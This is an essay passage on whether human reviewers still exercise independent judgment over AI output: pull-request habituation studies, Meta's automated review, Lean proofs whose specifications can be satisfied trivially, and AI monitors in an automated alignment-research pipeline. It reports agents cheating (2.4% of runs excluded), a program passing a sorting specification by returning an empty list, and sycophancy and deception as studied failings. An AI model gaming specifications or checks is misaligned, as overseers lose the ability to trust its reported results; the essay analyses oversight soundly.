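A pull request gives a reviewer more to look at than a one-line command, and more time to do it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether reviewers still become more lenient as they gain experience with AI-written pull requests. They used records of pull requests that coding agents, including GitHub's Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex, submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects over about seven months of 2025. They studied the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total. They sorted the reviews into ten equal groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

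| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This gap is smaller mainly because each half averages over a longer stretch of experience. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

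Reviewers were still far from approving everything. Even in the last tenth, they only commented in more than half of the reviews, without approving the change or asking for a new version. The typical reviewer had seen just 17 agent pull requests, so the study cannot show what happens after thousands.

Yu and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the rise in approval of agents' pull requests. In the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers don't seem to have simply become more generous. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either, though a small change can be harder to judge than a large one.

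The most serious rival explanation is that the agents got better. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues reply that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the two effects are very hard to separate with 17 reviews from a typical person. When Yu and colleagues analyzed each agent separately, only Copilot showed a rise in approval that was clearly more than chance.

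Reviewers may also have got better at using agents, a possibility that Yu and colleagues do not discuss. The person who reviews an agent's work is sometimes the person who assigned it. With practice, people learn which jobs an agent can handle and how to describe them, so they receive better code. This would explain why approval rose with experience only for agents' work.

Yu and colleagues think that the comments make habituation the more likely explanation. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points also wrote about half a comment less per review, whereas those whose approval rate stayed steady wrote as much as before. They argue that a reviewer with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments mostly record problems, not how closely someone looked for them, and a reviewer who reads good code line by line has little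 to write. We would therefore expect fewer comments whether the code had improved or reviewers were reading less closely.

The waiting time is also inconclusive. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each reviewer's history to 13.5 hours in the second, but the pull requests could have spent nearly all of that time in a queue.

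The study did not measure how many pull requests were faulty. Even a reviewer with perfect judgment would go from approving 28% to approving 42% if the share of acceptable work rose by that much. So the records show that reviewers approved agents' code more often, but not that they missed a larger share of the faults. Anthropic's experiment used a known, planted fault, but its setting was artificial. I would need a study with known faults in a real setting to attribute the effect on code review to habituation with any confidence.

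### More code for the same reviewers

The longer queues are consistent with a simple shortage of reviewers' time. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The average change that a person submitted also had 105.9% more lines of code. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to review. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

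With three times as much code and the same hours for review, people can spend a third as long on each line, let the queue grow or leave some of the code unread. In the records, a reviewer who approves faster under this pressure might look the same as one who has become habituated and stopped noticing what is on the screen. Only the first would go back to careful reading if the queue disappeared. The two problems need different remedies, and approval rates alone don't show which one a reviewer has.

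Meta responded with RADAR, a system that uses automated checks to approve changes it rates as low-risk. It has put more than 331,000 changes into use. These cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but that is weak evidence of how well RADAR reviews, since it selects the safest changes to begin with. RADAR affects human reviewers mainly through what it leaves them to review. If it removes mostly safe changes, faults make up a larger share of what people see, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

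The pressure extends beyond Meta. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of those surveyed, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Duma and colleagues, which found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that AI agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does happen. People who took part in reviews often steered the agent instead of inspecting the code independently. Someone who tells an agent what to change and then approves the result is partly reviewing their own work. If they forgot about "VIP20" when they gave the instructions, they may well forget it again when they read the code.

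### After the tests have passed

By the time a reviewer looks at a pull request, a continuous integration service has usually built the software and run its tests. The shop's colleague sees the service's green ticks above the discount fix. In principle, these checks should free reviewers to concentrate on problems that tests can't find.

*The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) looked for such a shift in 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI, then the most popular service of this kind on GitHub. After adoption, developers discussed pull requests less. Revisions did not fall correspondingly, so a lighter workload doesn't fully explain the drop in discussion. Reviewers may have stopped writing comments such as "this breaks the login page" because pull request authors now got that information directly from the service, which would be a gain. But if reviewers used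 the time they saved to raise deeper questions, they raised too few to make up for the comments that had disappeared.

A later study, *Quality Gatekeepers* (2021), found a similar pattern in 1,194 projects that had adopted code review bots, which comment automatically on pull requests. The projects merged more pull requests, and people communicated less. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021), a summary of related research, warns that people have less time to comment when a project merges changes faster, and that they may be talking by email or chat instead.

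Other evidence suggests that a passing build can attract reviewers. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) examined 578,000 automated builds from more than 1,000 projects and found that a build's result had a notable effect on how many people took part in the review, with passing builds tending to bring in more. This makes sense if people wait for the checks to pass before they spend time on a change, and two thirds of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they do this with AI-written code. None of these studies counted the faults reviewers caught, so they can't show whether a passing build makes reviewers less careful.

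Rahman and colleagues asked respondents more directly how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
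| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

People said they were warier of AI-written code in every row, but the type of change mattered more. Nearly three quarters would accept an AI-written cleanup based on the checks and their own reading. The discount fix could easily pass for a cleanup because it only converts some text to lower case. Reviewers who question only code that looks risky will tend to miss faults elsewhere.

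The questions about AI always came second and were worded slightly differently, so the gap between the columns may be larger than the real difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough* by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), a second paper on the same survey, reports a similar difference. Asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough, 41.0% of respondents chose tests that cover the risky behaviour for human-written code, but only 23.8% did for AI-written code. For AI-written code, more than half chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. Only 15.0% said that they trust the AI's output on difficult logic if the tests pass.

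These survey answers conflict with the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, in which experienced developers overseeing agents took passing tests as proof that code was correct. Both could be accurate, since developers may know that tests are not proof, and say so in a survey, yet treat them as proof when many more pull requests are waiting.

The gap between people's confidence in AI-assisted code and its quality predates coding agents. In 2022, when AI tools mostly suggested code as a person typed, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's, and the tools have changed a great deal since, but the experiment is an early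 warning that people can feel they have judged AI-written code well when they have not.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers' own accounts are the strongest evidence against widespread rubber-stamping. The 2026 survey included an open question about which review practices people had adopted or dropped since AI-written pull requests became common. Rahman and colleagues found 200 answers substantial enough to classify, of which 125 (62.5%) described more active checking. Respondents wrote about running the code themselves, reading the tests more sceptically and trying unusual inputs. One had stopped skimming routine-looking code and test additions because AI-written tests often miss important cases.

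The 125 are about 52% of the 239 respondents. The true share who check more could be higher, because nobody asked the others directly, or lower, because people may not always follow the practice they describe. People who volunteer for a survey on reviewing AI-written code are also likely to care about doing it well.

An eye-tracking experiment shows how such an answer can be sincere but misleading. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, varying which ones between participants. They recorded how long participants looked at each passage and how far their eyes jumped between points. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming.

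People looked longer at passages with the AI label, by as much as 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex passage. The length of their eyes' jumps didn't change. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but according to Khojah and colleagues, they had spent more time on it without reading it in more detail. Others said they had treated all the code alike, but the label still drew their attention.

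The extra time may have helped, since Khojah and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The team planted faults in their own files too but didn't count how many each participant found, so the experiment can't show whether the label made people better reviewers. Participants were also probably more careful than usual, because they were in a quiet room with four files and an eye tracker.

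Records of real reviews are mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. This supports the survey, though the extra rounds may mean that the code needed more repairs rather than that reviewers looked harder. Salerno and colleagues cite another study in which projects merged pull requests faster, and with fewer comments and reviews, if an AI had co-written them than if people had written them alone.

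The survey and *Habituation at the Gate* conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Survey respondents mostly compared AI-written code with human-written code, or their current habits with their habits before agents arrived. Yu and colleagues compared people's earlier reviews of agents' code with their later ones. A reviewer could start by checking agents' code twice as carefully as a colleague's, slip to one and a half times as carefully, perhaps without noticing, and still truthfully report that they check AI-written code more.

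Being stricter with AI-written code may also help less than reviewers expect. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions to code, some of them wrong. Telling the developers that an AI had written a revision made no detectable difference to their decisions, but making the code more complex led them to accept more of the wrong revisions.

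## What people still have to check after a machine-checked proof

Complexity is less of a problem with a proof checker, because reviewers don't have to read the proof, which is the most complex part of the work. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), which describes a large recent proof in Lean, notes that once a proof passes the checker, nobody has to read it to know that its statement holds.

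In Lean, the definitions, the theorem and the proof are all code, and a successful check shows only that the theorem follows from those definitions, the stated assumptions and a few axioms. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof and carry on, but one command lists every axiom the theorem relies on, directly or indirectly, including any "sorry". For the main results of *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper, the command lists only Lean's three standard axioms.

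Checking a theorem's statement instead of its proof can save a reviewer a great deal of reading. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about fourteen million lines. Reading it at one line per second, forty hours a week, would take nearly two years. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Leaving aside the small chance of a fault in the checker, a reviewer who confirms that the Lean statement matches this can approve the proof unread and still exercise independent judgment, though few statements are as easy to check.

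### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the online shop asks an agent for a program that sorts prices, together with a proof that it works. A developer writes a specification that requires the output to be in ascending order for every list of prices. The agent submits a program that always returns an empty list.

A list is in ascending order if no item comes before a smaller one. An empty list has no items, so it can't break this rule. The proof checker correctly accepts the proof.

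The specification also has to constrain which prices appear in the output. Requiring every input price to appear there is not enough, because a program that drops repeated prices would still pass. The table shows three possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 3.

| Output | In ascending order | Includes every price in the input | Includes each price exactly as often as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty list) | Yes | No | No |
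| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a program provably puts every list in ascending order and meets the condition in the last column, it sorts prices correctly, because there is only one way to put a given collection of numbers in ascending order.

Everything in the developer's original specification was correct, and the final version keeps all of it, so the reader had to notice something missing. Another AI system may be poorly suited to this, since the models that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes were much worse at detecting missing facts than altered ones. A person can expose the gap by looking for the most useless program that would still satisfy the specification.

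Even the corrected version may not be what the shop needs. If the shop sorts whole orders by price, it may want the earlier of two equally expensive orders to come first, but the specification allows either arrangement. The reader can't discover this from the specification alone and has to know how the shop handles its orders.

A specification can also be wrong in its assumptions. Any program "correctly sorts every list with fewer than zero items", because no such list exists. Mistakes like this are harder to see inside a definition. Lean doesn't check that a definition matches its name, so someone could define "sorted" in a way that makes it true of every list. A perfectly worded theorem that a program's output is sorted would then hold even if the program did no sorting.

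Reviewers therefore have to read the definitions behind a statement, and the definitions behind those. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes such an audit for a theorem in quantum computing. AI agents wrote all the Lean code. One of the mathematicians behind the original theorem and the project's team then traced the main statement's definitions down to Lean's built-in notions, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the target statement, but it couldn't check whether that statement expressed the theorem correctly. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of review.

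### Do proofs need readers?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal proofs about programs would never deserve much belief, because nobody would read them. They held that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem as people read and reuse it, not because someone has derived it from axioms. The author explains the proof to colleagues, who look for holes. If the result is interesting, others simplify the proof, extend it and use it in their own work, and this will probably expose the error if the theorem is false. A proof that has only been published deserves less confidence. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

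De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected program proofs to miss out on the checking that happens when people discuss a proof and use it. Such proofs are long and dull, and each concerns a single program, so no one would describe one to a friend or build on it. A machine that printed "verified" would give its users nothing to discuss. They also objected that what people want from a program is informal while a specification is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other, and no formal proof can cover that step.

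Advocates of verification were scathing. Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, called his response *A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. Working proof checkers later provided the best answer to the objection about readers. If colleagues read a proof to find bad steps, a machine can do that better, and it would have rejected Kempe's proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the four-colour theorem as an example. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof relied on computer calculation. In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a version of about 60,000 lines that the proof assistant Rocq could check in full.

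Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter how often an AI gets a proof wrong, because the checker rejects a nonsensical proof and the AI tries again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand.

Advocates of machine-checked proof have won the argument about checking steps. The objection about the informal step still stands, and Kleppmann largely accepts it, since he expects the difficulty to move to defining the specification. Reuse also still matters, but now because it tests definitions. Thousands of people have built on Lean's definitions of whole numbers and addition, so a mistake there would soon have stopped someone from proving something obvious. A definition written for one project isn't tested this way. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that quantum field theory still lacks a formal definition.

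Mathematicians already rely on these certificates. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known geometry problem in May 2026, nine researchers checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the software company noze. By August, OpenAI was releasing results with a Lean proof as the guarantee. Readers of the May proof could judge its method as well as its validity, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts called the method "clever" and "elegant".

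Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* shows how an expert may respond to a machine-checked proof. Yuen had proved a weaker form of a theorem in 2016 and always meant to return to it. When OpenAI announced the stronger form, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct, noting that "there's supposedly a Lean formalization". The presumption is sensible, and Yuen doesn't present it as anything more, but it adds no evidence that the theorem proved in Lean is the one OpenAI announced.

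### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The statement it proved was much harder to check than Fermat's Last Theorem. Physicists use the theory constantly, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. There is a million-dollar prize for showing this and proving that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

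A Lean theorem can be named after a famous result without stating that result. In *New Member*, a July 2025 post on Lean's discussion forum, Washburn (2025) asked for feedback on a 9,250-line proof of both halves of the Yang–Mills problem, with no "sorry" and no added axioms. The final theorem is that an object exists satisfying a condition called "is_pure_su3_ym". Whether this has anything to do with Yang–Mills theory depends on how the code defines that condition, and Washburn built the proof on his own framework. Fifteen months later, physicists still regarded a proof of the first half alone as major news.

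OpenAI gave its proof to five physicists. Lausson (2026) reports in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that they were at first the only people allowed to read it. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the group. The other members were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, who had written the official description of the problem with Edward Witten.

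The committee relied on Lean to check the individual steps. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal argument (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). By 12 November they had affirmed the Lean proof (Linford, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, 2026). The 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

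On 25 November Douglas and colleagues explained that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

Their statement doesn't specify what the first theorem lacked, but such a theorem can fall short by allowing trivial cases. In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten ask for a non-trivial theory. The usual axioms for a quantum field theory also hold for theories in which particles never interact, much as an empty list is in ascending order. A correct proof that something satisfies those axioms could therefore have nothing to do with the strong force.

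This is good evidence of independent judgment. Although Lean had accepted the proof, the committee declined to treat the theorem as proof of the announcement until the construction met further conditions. OpenAI's claim turned out to be true, but the committee had found a gap between the theorem and the claim that would have let a false result through. It also criticised the submission for not properly crediting the earlier work it builds on, which proof checkers don't test for.

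One case isn't enough to estimate a catch rate, though, and the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The reviewers had a single theorem to judge, one of them had helped write the problem, and the whole field was watching.

Some mathematicians objected to the secrecy. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quoted a statement demanding immediate release because "understanding should develop in the open". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would presumably have agreed, since five readers chosen by the author are a small part of the process they described. Physics depends on that process even more than mathematics does. Douglas (2026) points out in *Axioms for physical reasoning* that most results in theoretical physics are not theorems and rest on arguments that the community trusts.

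The committee replied that the weak theorem and the missing credit were reasons to hold such material for a short, fixed period, so that it could be published with an account of what it establishes. But it accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, so it released everything else it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed and with the known problems listed. The episode supports reading a theorem's statement before announcing the result. It gives weaker support for doing so in private, because outside experts might have spotted the weak theorem just as quickly.

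### Simpler proofs within days

In the same week as the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least about 2^(δ*n*) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number δ above zero.

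Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). The exponent per variable is then 1/√log *n*, which eventually falls below any fixed δ as *n* grows. It shrinks very slowly, since √log *n* is only about 3.7 for a million variables.

A reader of the formal statement would have to check the order of its words. The claim that matters is "There is a program that quickly gives the right answer for every puzzle." If the statement instead said "For every puzzle, there is a program that quickly gives the right answer," it would be trivially true, because for any particular puzzle, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right. A complexity theorist would spot the difference at once, and the remaining definitions, of a program and a step, are among the most familiar in the field. Checking this statement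 takes far less work than checking the one for Yang–Mills.

People soon did more than check the statement. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (*Computational Complexity* blog, 28 October 2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers published simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A Claude model had found its main algorithm in mid-October.

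This looks like a faster version of the social process of 1979. It added little to the case that OpenAI's steps were valid, because Lean had already checked them, but it did give a reason to think that the formal theorem meant what everybody took it to mean. Someone who writes a simpler algorithm starts from their own understanding of 3-SAT and of running time, so a mistake in OpenAI's definitions would not carry over. A shorter proof also lets other people see why the result is true. The researchers contributed much less human judgment if they asked an AI to shorten the proof and only checked that Lean still accepted it.

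Even in this case, some experts were relying on work they hadn't vouched for. A 1 November post on *Computational Complexity* begins by assuming that the proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct. Aaronson wrote that people were still struggling to digest earlier results when this one arrived. Most of the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month settle less famous questions, and there is no reason to expect that each result will get several simpler proofs.

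### Specifications for 123 libraries

Few people will spend their free time looking for a more elegant proof that a software library doesn't crash. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic writes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that this kind of work used to take experts years. The proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years.

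Users get some of the benefit of a machine-checked proof even if no one reads the specification. Nobody can prove that code is free of a certain kind of error while the error is still there, so in some libraries Claude had to fix bugs before it could finish the proof.

The rest of the benefit depends on what people think the theorems prove. One result, for a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, proves that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover other programs that use the library, other kinds of error, or larger inputs.

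| Part of the statement | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| "single-threaded" | Programs that run several tasks at once |
| "test programs built from the library" | Programs that use the library in other ways |
| "memory error" | Wrong answers and other kinds of fault |
| "up to a set size" | Larger inputs |

These limits are reasonable, and the statement discloses them. But a developer who hears only that the library has been "formally verified" may use it in a program that runs many tasks at once, which the theorem doesn't cover. Someone who knows how people use the library has to judge whether the test programs resemble that use. It is unclear how many of the 123 specifications such a person has read. If Claude wrote both a specification and its proof, and nobody else read the specification, then a person who approves the library because it has a proof is only repeating the tool's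 result.

Reading all 123 specifications would be practical. At one day each, it would take about half a working year, a small fraction of the effort that went into seL4. Much of the content probably repeats, since the absence of memory errors means nearly the same thing in every library, so one careful reading of the common definitions could serve many proofs. The limits on inputs and use are specific to each library, and its maintainers are the best people to check them.

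People who check specifications might not keep reading them carefully. The Yang–Mills committee found that a statement was too weak, but it had only one to examine. Someone reading a hundred specifications, nearly all of them sound, would be in much the same position as the radiologists who missed more cancers when cancers were rare. A missing condition is also easier to overlook than a tumour, because nothing on the page shows it.

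## Human review of AI-checked experiments and papers

When a proof passes the checker, the theorem follows from its definitions. No tool can offer a similar guarantee for an experiment, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Even if the code runs without errors and the paper reports every number accurately, the results won't support the conclusion if the experimenters compared the wrong things or measured something other than what they intended.

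### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that look for ways to train bad habits out of small language models. This is a type of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen and colleagues chose ten habits, including deception and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

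Five agents work on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposes a training method, writes a program to carry it out and describes it in a short paper. One AI monitor reads the program to make sure it doesn't use test data or copy a stronger model's answers, and another checks that the program matches the paper. If both approve, the program trains the model for about 30 minutes and a separate evaluator scores the result. The agent then sees how its method compares with the others and tries again.

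The score is the share of the possible improvement that the model has made. For example, a model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has made 75% of the possible improvement. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a measure of success.

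The agents produced 1,601 methods in total. Chen and colleagues say this is far more than people could inspect by rerunning them, and that the short papers are meant to let a person understand a method and perhaps verify it. But the process doesn't require anyone to read the papers, and reading them all at an hour each would take one person 40 weeks.

| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
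| Do the benchmarks measure the right behaviour? | People, who inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark |
| Does the program follow the rules and match its paper? | Two AI monitors |
| Did the model's behaviour improve? | Automatic scoring, some of it by AI judges |
| Did the model keep its general abilities? | Automatic scoring on three further benchmarks |
| Does the improvement carry over to new conversations? | An AI auditor that invents the conversations, and an AI judge |
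| Did the agent cheat? | An AI monitor, with a second AI review of anything suspicious |

On the strength of the AI monitors' findings, Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs for cheating.

The human base of trust therefore consists largely of the work people did on the benchmarks before the agents started. Inspecting 25 examples is enough to reveal a badly broken benchmark but can easily miss a modest number of errors. If 5% of a benchmark's answers were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong answers about 28% of the time. The inspection also had other purposes, such as confirming that a model's bad answers showed the intended failing and not just confusion about the question. Using several benchmarks for each problem also limits the damage from one bad benchmark.

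A method can pass the check on general abilities even if it lowers the model's score. Chen and colleagues report that the winning methods preserve general capability, but their evaluator rejects a method only if the score falls by more than chance could readily explain. With a few hundred test questions, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points can pass. On a test of following instructions, the winning method for each of the ten problems lowered the model's score, and five of them lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

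Chance could explain any one of these drops, but if it explained them all, the probability of ten drops in ten tests would be about 1 in 1,000, the same as ten heads in a row. This figure is rough because the tests used the same prompts and some used the same model. A reviewer would easily notice the pattern in the ten pairs of scores, but would have no reason for concern if shown only ten passes.

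### Errors that automated checks miss

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to find out what AI reviewers overlook. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the authors' statements that they had registered their plans in advance and had reported everything they measured. Without those statements, readers can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked.

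This fits the difficulty AI checkers had with facts missing from medical notes. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements, but no human reviewers took part, so the study can't show that people would have caught the seven. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors, and some may not be real.

Combining the systems also creates more work for people. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it caught, and all the systems together made more than 3,600. Litvak didn't assess how many of the other comments were right. Some probably were, since the original papers had flaws, but somebody would have to read the comments to find out.

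Papers written by AI agents also contain real numbers that are mislabeled. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers from a project in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. They tried to trace 211 reported results back to the agents' files and found 53 that the files didn't support. Of those, 47 were numbers that appeared in the files but meant something different, such as a standard deviation that the paper presented as an average. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the resources needed for a quantum computation, but the 1.57 in the agent's files was a running time in seconds.

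The obvious automated check looks for each number in the files, but it accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported results because most of those numbers are there. An AI verifier that saw the same evidence as the human annotators accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. It was right about 78 of the 85 results it certified, but it certified only 23% of all results. More than half of the results it did not certify were also correct, so a reviewer cannot reject a result just because the program did not certify it.

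AI judges can also disagree when assessing the integrity of a whole paper. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge assess 30 of the papers under the same rules, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. A reader who knows only that a paper passed can't tell how demanding the judge was.

An experiment can be badly designed even if every number is right. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took designs from published machine learning papers and used AI to insert one flaw into each, typically changing about 2% of the text. They then asked AI models which version was sounder. After the easiest pairs were removed, 1,858 remained, and the best models chose the original in about 78% to 79% of them, counting only pairs they got right in both orders. Real reviewers usually see only one version of a design. When the models scored each version separately,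 the best one rated the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models often detected the flaw but discounted it, for instance because the flawed procedure was common practice or the design described it in detail. But some of their apparent mistakes may be defensible. People with graduate training in the field checked a sample of the pairs, including 79 that three leading models had all got wrong. They judged that 27 of those 79 had no clear flaw. They often agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it made the experiment worse.

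### Looking for reasons to disagree

The largest trial of AI reviewers so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received an AI review and at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports a survey of reviewers and the senior colleagues who oversaw them. Of the respondents, 49.4% said the AI review missed points that a human would probably have caught, and 46.6% said it raised concerns that a human would have struggled to find. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

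These answers suggest that the AI review had little influence on people who knew the subject and had other reviews to read. But the answers come from volunteers describing their own thinking, and nobody knew which errors the papers contained. People may also be easier to influence when they find a question hard to judge.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first said how likely each answer was, then saw the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and gave new probabilities. They knew the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving their final probabilities.

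GPT-4 was right about 75% of the questions. Participants got 73% or 74% right, depending on their group, so on average they would have done about as well by accepting all of its answers. On the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, both seeing its answer and doing their own research made participants more confident in that answer. Their confidence rose less than when GPT-4 was right, so the research had some value. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model.

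Finding nothing against an answer can be a good reason to trust it more. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. Someone who finds no problem should then raise their confidence to about 81%. But when the answer is wrong, 30% of people would find the problem and lose all confidence in it, so average confidence should fall to about 57%. Recchia and colleagues found that average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing. With only 12 wrong answers in the study, the online material on those topics may also have been unusually misleading.

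Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for researching each question, but these didn't improve accuracy. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Giving reviewers a tool's own advice on how to check its work seems a poor way to make them independent of it.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the AI and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they talked to the assistant least. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of two-choice questions and guesses the others, scoring 60%, while the AI scores 75%. By accepting the AI's answer whenever they don't know, the person scores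 80% without assessing its reasoning. They catch a fifth of the AI's errors, but would catch none if the questions were too hard for them to know any of the answers.

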